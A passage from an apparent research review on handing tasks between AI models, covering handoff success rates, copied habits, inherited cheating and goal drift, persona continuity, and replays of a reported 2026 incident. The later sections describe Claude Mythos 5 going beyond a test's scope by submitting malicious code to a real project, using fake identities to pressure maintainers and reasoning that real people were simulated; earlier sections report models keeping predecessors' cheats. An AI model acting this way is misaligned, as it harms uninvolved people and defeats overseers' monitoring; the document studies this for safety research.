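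On 200 questions from BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, Sol recovered 95.8% of its advantage after taking over from Luna. Luna's searches seem to have been useful, since Sol needed about three fewer steps than when it started fresh. But the escalation cost more than either using Sol alone or abandoning Luna's search and restarting. Downshifts recovered 56.7% of Sol's advantage and kept 76.8% of the savings from using Luna.

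An old search result is probably easier to ignore than a bad edit to a file, which could explain why a weaker model's work did less harm here. But both tests used only the full transcript, so they can't show whether dropping it would have helped.

### Other explanations for the coding results

The four interfaces differ in whether Opus is told about the change of model, as well as in the amount of text. The full transcript doesn't mention the change, so Haiku's steps appear as Opus's own, while the other three interfaces mention a previous agent. Opus might therefore do better without the transcript partly because it is told that another agent made the edits.

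Ganz and colleagues tested this for Claude escalations by keeping the full transcript and adding a message that a previous agent, using a different model, had produced it. Recovery rose from 48% to 55%, compared with 64% without the transcript. The message could therefore account for nearly half of the benefit of dropping the transcript. But it may also have had no effect, because the rise amounts to only 1.2 points in the success rate and has no published interval. Sol's gain of 12.2 points is harder to explain this way, but the researchers didn't try the message with the GPT pair or on downshifts. A full test would vary the true author and the stated author separately.

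Each condition had one run per task. The intervals for differences in success rates reflect some of the noise from this, but the recovery percentages have no intervals and depend on a single set of runs by each model working alone. If Opus had scored two points lower by chance, the 46% in the worked example would have been 52%. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of that size between identical setups on the same benchmark.

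The study also has no sham swap, in which Opus takes over from another copy of Opus, so it can't separate the effect of changing models from the effect of the interruption.

### Interruption without a new model

Interruption can lower success rates even when the model stays the same. *ContinuityBench* interrupts agents during customer service, app and terminal tasks, then has them resume from the environment as they left it. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. This drop of nearly 14 points is larger than the 10-point gap between Opus alone and Opus continuing Haiku's transcript, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

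Some agents resumed with only a structured summary, and others with the summary and the full history of actions. The summary alone did better in 11 of 18 settings. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would do better in at least 11 settings about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the extra history does harm.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points in 75 software tasks, such as after its first edit or its first test result. Either another copy of Qwen or a different model (Gemma 4 31B or Devstral Small 2) then took over the frozen files. The new agent received no history, the full trace of Qwen's work, or one of two kinds of notes. They measured effort in events, meaning the new agent's actions and the results it got back.

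| Model that takes over from Qwen | Solved, files only | Solved, with full trace | Median events, files only | Median events, with full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The trace cut the number of events by 57–59% for all three models. Qwen benefited from its own history about as much as the other two did, which suggests that the extra effort came from losing the record and not from changing the model. Notes cut events by 20–46%. When KC and Budathoki repeated the Qwen-to-Qwen takeovers three times from 40 of the points, the reductions ranged from 43% to 59%.

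Another experiment tested whether traces from the same model help an agent more than traces from other models. Devstral took over runs started by Devstral, Gemma and Qwen. Its own traces reduced the number of events it needed by 45%, compared with 46% for Gemma's and 58% for Qwen's. These figures show no sign that Devstral benefits more from its own traces, though they aren't strictly comparable because the runs were interrupted at different points.

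The effects on success were smaller and less certain. The full trace helped all three models, while notes clearly helped only Devstral. The success rates include 61 points where Qwen's files already solved the task, so the new agent only had to avoid breaking them.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that Sol did better without Luna's transcript. One reason may be that no model here is much stronger than Qwen. Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and gained the most from the trace, which is consistent with the downshift results. The studies also presented the earlier work differently. KC and Budathoki gave the new agent the trace as historical evidence and told it to check the trace against the files, whereas Ganz and colleagues put the old model's steps in the new model's own turns.

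An earlier experiment agrees more closely with the escalation results. In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 took over terminal tasks that the weaker GPT-4o mini had failed. They did best when given only the environment GPT-4o mini had left, worse with a summary of its actions, and worst with its full history. Their average success rate was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Part of that drop is misleading because Letta kept only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, which were probably harder than average.

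### What a good handoff record contains

The length of a record matters less than whether it makes the state of the task clear. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 739 synthetic tasks, which GPT-5 had left unfinished. In these tasks, earlier choices and completed actions limit what should happen next. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task. The three short records had the same length limit.

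| What GPT-5.4 received | Met every requirement |
|---|---|
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| The most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| An organised list of facts, commitments, finished actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The correct state of the task, spelled out | 85.3% |

The last two rows suggest that even with the full history, GPT-5.4 often failed to work out what was settled and what was left to do. Stating this clearly doesn't guarantee the right action. In 19 tasks, the list recorded that an address had already been updated, but the six models repeated the update in 2 of 114 attempts.

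The advantage of the organised list also depends on the scoring. Under the benchmark's own criteria, all six models met every requirement more often with the list than with the recent transcript. When Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to match the tool's output, GPT-5.4 still did better with the list, but the other five did worse.

### Choosing when to switch

A company would usually switch when the cheap model appears to be stuck, rather than at a fixed step. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a rule to detect signs of this, such as repeated or invalid actions. They tested it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with Qwen3.5-9B handing over to Qwen3.6-27B. The pair completed 159 of 274 tasks with the rule and 137 when the switch always came after 16 actions, at almost the same cost.

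In one task, the agent had to put a clean ladle on a dining table. The smaller model picked up the ladle with its second action, then kept putting it down and picking it up again without washing it. The larger model took over after the ninth action and finished the task in six more. The exact timing of the switch may not matter much. On 34 tasks that the smaller model had failed, the larger one finished 21 when it took over at the step a teacher model had recommended, 23 when it took over three steps earlier and 18 when it took over three steps later.

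An escalation can fail because the old model left a hopeless situation or because the new model handled a good one badly. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) separate these causes using two versions of the same model, one trained on demonstrations and one trained further by reinforcement learning. They tested all four combinations of starting and finishing version, including the two with no change of model.

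In ALFWorld, they let the starter work until it was exactly two correct actions from success. They then copied that state and had both versions continue from identical copies. A run that never got so close counted as a failure, so

success = share of runs that get within two actions × share of those that the finisher completes

In an invented example, a better finisher completes 80% of the runs that get this far, instead of 50%. This adds 3 percentage points to overall success if the starter gets this far in 10% of runs, and 18 points if it does so in 60%.

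Liu and Qian found this pattern. On one set of tasks, the version with reinforcement learning got within two actions of success about six times as often as the version without it, and it was also better at finishing. Using it to finish a task helped more when it had also started the task. The same was true for models of three sizes on a travel-planning benchmark. A strong model that takes over mid-task may therefore add little because the earlier model has left it few tasks it can still complete.

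### Mixing models at every step

After a single handover, the new model has to continue from a long stretch of another model's work. A post on the SWE-bench website describes an August 2025 experiment that instead chose at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step. The combination solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 32 for GPT-5 alone and 33 for Sonnet 4 alone. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain the difference. But when the researchers alternated the two models on all 500 tasks, the pair solved 333, more than either model alone.

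GPT-5 with Sonnet 4 was the only combination that solved more tasks than either of its models alone. GPT-5 mini with the much weaker GPT-5 nano solved 20, compared with 32 for mini alone and 16 for nano alone. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were the only pair close in ability, so neither was constantly working from a weaker model's steps. Each model also had regular chances to correct the other, which a single handoff doesn't allow.

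### Continuing another model's reasoning

Model swaps are simpler to test in mathematical reasoning because the second model inherits no files. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a smaller model finish partial solutions to 5,000 problems. They cut off the solutions after 25%, 50% and 75% of their total surprisal, as measured by the model that wrote them.

| Started by | Finished by | Finisher alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
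|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B did worse when either model wrote a short start to the solution than when it worked alone, even though both of those models are better than Llama at these problems. A longer start usually helped, as expected, since it contains more of the solution.

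Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning transfers better within a family of models. Their figures don't support this well, since Llama 3.1 8B did better at every truncation point when continuing Gemma 3 4B's reasoning than when continuing Llama 3.1 70B's. Gemma 3 4B also scored higher on the math problems alone (68.1% against 60.8% for Llama 3.1 70B), so the quality of the partial solution may matter more than the family of the model that wrote it. The models also got different prompts for continuing a solution and for writing a whole one. Having each model finish its own truncated solutions would show whether the prompt or the interruption caused some of the losses.

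Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models could solve problems normally beyond their ability when given the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution. For each model, they chose problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. On a shared set of maths problems, none of the ten models tested this way solved more than 9.2%. Qwen3-1.7B did no better with a start from Qwen3-235B, which had supplied some of its training examples, than with a start from other models. Success on coding problems reached 47.3%, but most of the supplied reasoning already contained the answer.

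Haiku and Luna gained much more in the software tasks when a stronger model started the work. The weaker models could solve many of those tasks alone, and the stronger model had often changed the files before the swap. Half a proof is useful only to a model that can finish it, but a correct edit counts towards the solution even if the next model doesn't understand it.

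## Experiments that swap the model: habits, goals and identity

When a model takes over a task, the transcript shows it the unfinished work and how the old model searched, reasoned and checked its results. The new model may copy these habits. If the old model had drifted from its goal, the new one may drift too.

### Copied habits

In *New Model, Old Habits* (October 2026), Choi and colleagues looked for copied habits in three kinds of linked tasks. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six compatible products, one per session, from a shared budget. In the travel tasks, each session adds a traveller whose plans depend on those of earlier travellers. In the search tasks, each session adds a condition to a hard question.

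The researchers paired Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma 4 31B. They swapped the models in both directions after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. The new model normally received the old one's full history, including its reasoning. This requirement ruled out current Claude, GPT and Gemini models because their standard interfaces hide the raw reasoning.

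They measured how far each habit moved towards the old model's:

shift = (v_swap − v_new) / (v_old − v_new)

Here v_old and v_new are the two models' averages when each works from its own history, and v_swap is the new model's average after it inherits the old model's history. For example, if the old model writes 10 words per search query, and the new one writes 4 with its own history but 9 after the swap, the shift is (9 − 4) / (10 − 4), or about 0.83. A shift of 0 means the new model's habit didn't change, 1 means it matches the old model's, and a negative value means it moved away from the old model's. The researchers left out habits on which the two models barely differ, because dividing by a tiny difference would give meaningless values.

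The table shows some of the shopping results for the two Qwen models.

| Habit | 4B alone | 27B alone | Shift when 27B inherits from 4B | Shift when 4B inherits from 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per query | 3.82 | 8.18 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Sessions with a repeated query | 8% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Steps that mention the budget | 46% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Steps that mention checking | 25% | 32% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
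| Sessions with no purchase | 17% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The larger model's queries shrank to about 4.5 words and the smaller model's grew to about 7.9. Query length also moved most of the way in swaps between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, which are closer in ability, so the effect doesn't require a large gap in ability.

The last row is less symmetrical. The larger model ended about 14% of sessions without buying anything after it inherited the smaller one's history, but the smaller model still did so in about 15% of sessions with the larger one's history. The larger model's history seems to have improved the smaller model's searches more than its ability to complete a purchase. The larger model may also have failed because the smaller one's purchases left it with too little money or no compatible product.

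These figures describe a selected set of habits. Claude Fable 5.1 helped propose the habits, and the researchers counted them using fixed rules and mostly kept those that clearly distinguished the two Qwen models. In the search tasks, most habits moved back towards the new model's own after the harness replaced the long history with a summary.

### Performance after a swap

Inheriting a history also changed how many tasks the new model completed. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B working alone scored nearly 50 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-4B working alone, and the smaller model gained about 35 points when it inherited the larger one's history. Across all pairs, swap directions and tasks, the gap between the two models' solo scores correlated strongly with the change in score after a swap (r = 0.93).

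Part of this correlation could be an artefact, because both quantities subtract the new model's solo score, so a chance error in that score shifts them in the same direction. But chance could hardly explain a gain of 35 points, since each kind of task had at least 150 sequences.

A stronger model may leave more correct work behind, so Choi and colleagues kept only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures before the swap. The changes became smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91.

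The matched comparison doesn't prove that habits caused the change in scores, because matched histories can still differ. Successful shopping sessions all end with the same purchase, since success requires buying one particular product, but failed sessions can end with different wrong products or none, and with different amounts of money left. Two travel plans can both pass without being the same. Even when two agents buy the same product, one transcript may record prices and rejected options that the other lacks. The new model could use that information without copying any habits.

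A weaker model's history can occasionally help. On a set of only 20 sequences of physics problems, DeepSeek scored 52.7% with Qwen3.5-4B's history and 44.9% with its own. It hit its output limit in 6.3% of the later sessions with the inherited history, compared with 15.2% with its own, so the inherited history may have kept it from writing too much.

### Pruning and summarising the history

Choi and colleagues tried two ways to stop habits from spreading. Pruning deletes the old model's reasoning but keeps its actions, their results and its answers. Summarising replaces each earlier session with a summary, which Qwen3.5-27B always wrote. The table gives the new model's average score across the three kinds of task.

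| Swap | Full history | Pruned | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

Pruning and summarizing the history each reduced copying in both directions. For example, the shift in the larger Qwen model's query length fell from 0.85 with the full history to 0.70 with pruning and 0.46 with summaries. Pruning leaves the old searches in the record, so the new model can still copy them.

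Less copying helped only when the new model was the stronger one, and even then it did worse than with its own history. Weaker models lost about half their score. This matches the pattern in the coding handoffs. However, the deleted reasoning contained intermediate results and checks, so the weaker models lost useful information as well as good examples. The summaries also attributed the work to a previous assistant, which could itself have reduced copying.

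The researchers then tested sequences with three swaps. They summarised only the weaker model's sessions when the stronger model took over, and left the history unchanged when the weaker model took over. This beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order, and beat summarising both models' sessions in 11 of the 16.

### Inherited cheating and inherited goals

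The behaviour a model inherits can include misconduct. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes tasks in which a weaker model has already cheated or written a false record before another model takes over. The new model has to find the problem, repair it and report it honestly. Frontier models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat remained in the final code. The new model often pointed out the cheat but kept it. Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor changed had mixed effects.

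A model may keep a cheat without adopting the goal behind it, simply because it is reluctant to undo work it wasn't asked to change. Menon and colleagues tested goals more directly with their stock-trading simulation. An agent had to maximise profit while receiving messages meant to make it care about the environment. GPT-4o mini gave in to this pressure over the course of 30 steps, but the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had each newer model continue from GPT-4o mini's transcript for another 10 steps.

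In a second version, the prompt told the agent to cut emissions until the fund reached a certain size and then return to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and the first 10 steps of the second, and then a newer model took over. The researchers also built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pressured it to treat the sickest first.

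| What GPT-4o mini had done before the swap | Newer models that consistently returned to the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| Trading: 30 steps under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Trading: 16 steps on emissions, then 10 more | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Trading: 32 steps on emissions, then 10 more | GPT-5.1 |
| Hospital: under pressure | All except Qwen3-235B |
| Hospital: after a scheduled change of goal | All except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning |

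The other models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. In the trading simulation under pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further after taking over. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt added a requirement to use the whole budget.

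The transcript may not be the only cause of the drift. The new model also inherited GPT-4o mini's stocks, and the drift score counts everything the fund holds. After the 32-step phase, most models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones. An agent with a clean transcript and the same portfolio might also fail to sell the stocks it inherited. Agents in the simulation also received praise for drifting, so the transcript could contain encouragement from others as well as GPT-4o mini's example. Testing the new model with only the drifted portfolio, and then with only the transcript, would separate their effects.

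The hospital results suggest that the setting matters a lot. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the hospital runs also involved different values. In the trading simulation, all the runs under pressure started from one GPT-4o mini transcript, with 10 repeats per model, so they can't show how often drifted histories in general have this effect.

### The same persona on different models

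*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent stays the same when its persona, memories and rules are loaded onto a new model, as companies often assume. The tests, run in November 2026, used GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model received the same persona (a workplace assistant that never bends the rules) and three memories of refusing to cut corners.

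The test had three turns. First, the agent said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Then it chose an action in a workplace scenario. Finally, the user pushed back and the agent chose again. The researchers used 96 items from 12 regulated fields and ran each item five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. Another model judged both the promises and the choices.

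| Model | Promised strong compliance | Complied after pushback | Complied without the persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 100% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| GLM | 100% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

Kang and colleagues call the difference between what agents promise and what they do a "say-do gap". It ranged from 2.9% for Gemma to 6.2% for GLM. Because every agent promised to comply, the gap equals the rate of non-compliance, and the promises can't be used to predict which model will break the rules. More specific questions might have revealed differences.

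The persona and memory files raised Gemma's score by 5.8 points, moving it from last place to first, but had no clear effect on the other two models. A further note told the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity had not, and this made no measurable difference to any model.

The researchers conclude that identity survives some model changes and not others. Compliance differed by 3.3 points between Gemma and GLM, 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, and only 0.7 between GLM and DeepSeek. Repeating the test with the same model changed its score by less than a point. But the evidence for the two larger differences is weak. The interval for Gemma and DeepSeek runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points and isn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

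Each model in this study started afresh with the same files rather than taking over from another partway through, so the "drift" is the ordinary difference between two models given the same prompt. This is a reasonable test of an upgrade between sessions, but it can't show what a new model would pick up from the old one's transcript. The memories were also invented for the test, and an agent's real memories might carry traces of the model that wrote them.

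### Notes and fixed records

Goyal and Ray (2026), cited by Kang and colleagues, studied such memories in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B turn 48 synthetic histories into memory, then had each model answer 160 questions per history from its own memory and from the other's. The two memory formats were free-form notes and a fixed set of records, such as one containing a project, the word "deadline" and a date.

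| Format | Llama, own memory | Llama, Qwen's memory | Qwen, own memory | Qwen, Llama's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Changing the writer of the notes raised Llama's accuracy by 9.9 points and lowered Qwen's by 13.3, but made little difference for the fixed records. Both models did better with Qwen's notes, so the quality of the notes seems to matter more than whether a model can understand another's style. Goyal and Ray instead describe the notes as closely tied to the model that wrote them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. Rewriting notes in the new model's style did not improve results in a partial test.

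Two other formats involved no writing by a model. With the full history, Llama answered 71% of questions correctly and Qwen 91%. When a search system supplied only selected passages, their scores fell to 53% and 56%, mostly because the search missed the evidence. An agent can therefore seem to forget its past for reasons unrelated to the model that answers.

Lost information is also hard to restore. Rewriting the notes without the original history never brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it had with fresh notes. When the rewrite drew on the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it ran out of output space. The fixed records did well partly because the researchers designed them around the facts in these histories. Such records would not capture a habit or a speaking style.

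### One mind or several

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that changes models remains the same individual. Anyone who attributes beliefs or intentions to the agent, even as a useful fiction, faces this question, whether or not the agent is conscious.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that a model swap puts successive minds in one conversation. Their argument has four steps:

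1. Within a conversation, a model's cache carries internal states forward, including some that resemble beliefs and intentions. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", for example, a representation of "rabbit" became active before it began the next line.
2. A new model can't use these states and has to build its own from the transcript.
3. The new states may differ in content. A model that takes over after the words "His hunger" may plan to end the line with "habit" instead.
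4. A swap therefore replaces nearly all of these states at once, and not because of any reasoning or new evidence. Beckmann and Butlin think this is better described as a new mind than as a change within one.

On this view, moving the same model to another server is different, because the model rebuilds almost the same states from the transcript. The second step is open to question, since Heo and colleagues had some success translating caches between related models. Nobody has shown that a plan such as "rabbit" survives the translation, but the barrier may be technical.

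The opposing views identify the agent with something that outlasts the model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread, so a new model that takes over the thread continues the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes a similar position as an engineering principle, defining an agent by its identity, memory and code and treating the model as replaceable. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) also allows that an agent can keep its individual history when the model changes, but notes that the new model may use the same memories differently.

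*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues, against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that characters persist. Birch argues that a lasting companion is an illusion, because a different computer may handle each reply and only the text connects them. Keeling and Street answer that the character arises between the user and the model as each predicts the other, rather than inside a model, and that several models can sustain it. They call the character a "real pattern", meaning that we can predict the conversation more efficiently from the character's beliefs and desires than from the underlying computation.

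Beckmann and Butlin also consider a view on which a deep enough change of persona creates a new mind even when the model stays the same. In the Paul study, Fraile Navarro tested this kind of change by removing a persona and keeping the model, though the Paul persona may have been too shallow to count. One objection to the view is that people usually treat a man whose character changes after a brain injury as the same person, and a model with a new persona likewise keeps access to the earlier conversation.

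In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin changed Qwen3 32B's persona without changing the transcript. They gave the model a conversation that had drawn it into the role of a conscious being, then shifted its cached states for its own past words towards its usual assistant persona. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all 10 times without the edit and a "language model" all 10 times with it. The persona therefore depended partly on states that a model swap would discard. Swapping in a new model at that point could test whether it would rebuild the same persona from the text.

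Experiments can test several of the claims in this dispute. Kang and colleagues' results count against the assumption that the same files have the same effect on every model. Keeling and Street's view is also partly testable, because a character that becomes much harder to predict after a swap would be a weaker pattern. Testing Beckmann and Butlin's third step would require comparing the two models' internal states at the same point in a transcript, which none of these swap experiments did.

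But the experiments can't establish how much continuity makes two models one individual, or whether either has a mind. When Qwen3.5-27B inherits a shopping history and starts writing short queries, averaging 4.5 words, a defender of Chalmers's view can say that one agent has kept its habits, while Beckmann and Butlin can say that a second mind has copied the first. The query length is consistent with both interpretations.

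## Replays of real incidents and deployed conversations

Most of the experiments so far use tasks that researchers designed. An investigator can also start from a real event, such as an agent's attack on a stranger's software project, and look for what would have prevented it. The fork point is the moment just before the key action. The investigator restores the agent's record from that moment, edits one piece of information, and connects the agent to simulated tools so its actions have no real effects.

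A replay has to include everything the model received. Fraile Navarro could not reproduce Paul's failure by replaying the conversation word for word, because the cause was a missing part of the system prompt. Simulated tools are another weak point, because the simulator has to make up a result whenever the agent tries something that isn't in the record.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well agents could break into a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

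In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts how Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and then submitted malicious code to a public software project, expecting a machine in the test to download code from it. The project belonged to people with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainers to accept the code. They refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

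Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The simplest explanation is that it attacked them because it believed they weren't real. A replay can test this by correcting the belief.

### Editing what the agent remembers

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran this test for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They used compaction, in which the harness replaces a long record with a summary so that the agent can continue within its memory limit. The attack had lasted through nine rounds of compaction, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the run when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then edited the summary. Editing a summary is easier than editing a full transcript because a new fact has to be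 consistent with only a few pages of text.

The researchers wrote 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that nothing in the test network used the project's software, and that the attack would affect real people. Each replay included between 0 and 16 of these, in steps of two, with the smaller sets picked at random. Starting from the edited summary, Mythos 5 either resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with Claude Opus 5 simulating the tools, or answered a direct question, such as whether the attack would harm a real person. It resumed the task 25 times for each of the nine set sizes.

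With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications did not change how often it attacked when it resumed the task, and with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

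With samples this small, continuing in 25 of 25 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%, and continuing in 3 of 25 with a rate between about 4% and 30%. But chance can't explain a fall from 25 to 3, so Mythos 5 clearly could act on the information in the summary. The 16 clarifications had already included a statement that the maintainers were out of scope, but that statement and the 15 supporting facts did not have the effect that a direct order in its own section did.

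The results suggest that a mistaken belief was not the main cause of the attack, provided that the model's answers show what it believed while working, which they may not. In some resumed runs, Mythos 5 went on reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also questioned it after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and the longer the attack went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. The tool results didn't justify this change. Opus 5 judged them to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

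The researchers replaced the words "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral terms in every condition, including the one with no clarifications, so the experiment can't show how much Mythos 5's own misleading summary contributed to the incident. The edited summary also kept a ranked list of next steps that included the attack. An agent that resumed the task was reading its own plan, while an agent that answered a question did not have to carry it out. Deleting the plan but keeping the facts would show how much of the persistence came from the plan.

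### Answers and actions in other models

Six of the seven models in the main comparison (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often continued the attack from summaries, even though they said, when asked about the same summaries, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it. Continuing the attack here includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one. Models that didn't continue usually left in place what Mythos 5 had already done to the maintainer.

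The gap between answers and actions depends partly on which question the models are asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Asking a model about harm also makes it think about harm, which it might not do while working. Among runs in which a model attacked, the share with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57% across models. Some of the gap may therefore come from models that had the relevant facts but didn't apply them. A third condition, in which the model answers the question and then resumes the task, would show whether considering the harm is enough to stop the model from attacking.

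Järviniemi and colleagues think inattention doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation.

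All these arguments supported letting the model continue, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped complete tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. Whatever its cause, the pattern would matter for oversight, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the excuse and approve the action.

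### Anthropic's replays of the same run

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October 2026. It replayed the transcript from several points, with a Claude model simulating the tools, and edited the record to make clear that real people were involved. Bot Mutiny gives these results for Mythos 5:

| Where the replay began | Outcome | Original record | Edited record |
|---|---|---|---|
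| Early | Began the attack | 83% | 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Stopped on its own | 2% | 5% |

The second row is a fairer comparison with AISI's replays than the first, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding that clarifications made no difference. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had already created an account and taken a first action against the maintainer. In both investigations, information about real people rarely stopped an attack already under way.

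The edits differed in content as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't establish Anthropic's suggestion that the attack gained a kind of "momentum". The early edit put a remark about possible harm into the model's own reasoning, while the later one changed the transcript to show that the developers were real. A worry in the model's own reasoning might persuade it more than a fact in the transcript. Making the same edit at every point would separate the effect of timing from the effect of content.

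Newer models did much better. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. Anthropic notes that these models continued from another model's record, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A model may copy its predecessor's approach, or it may behave more cautiously because the text doesn't read like its own.

Anthropic and AISI differ over why the newer models improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Based on the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think that recognising the test may partly explain Opus 5.5's better result.

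### When the agent suspects a simulation

In a replay, unlike in the original incident, the maintainer is simulated. An agent that says so is right, and its attack harms nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it suspected a simulation so often that they could not be confident of what its behaviour meant.

If an agent thinks its target is fake, it may attack when it would otherwise hold back, so the replay overstates the danger. A replay can also understate the danger, because an agent that suspects an alignment test may avoid an attack it would otherwise carry out.

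Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the agent says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. The researchers also cite OpenAI's report that its models showed simulation awareness at a rate of 0.76% in internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

### Why one incident cannot give a rate

A replayed incident can start from a state that few test designers would think to build. In this case, the state combined a mistaken rule, a series of honest failures and several summaries in which a guess had become the main plan. A replay can also rule out explanations of the event, as AISI's edits ruled out the idea that Mythos 5 only needed better information.

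But investigators choose an incident because something went wrong. The 83% figure is the chance of an attack from early points in one such run, and says nothing about how often agents reach a similar point. For a single kind of state,

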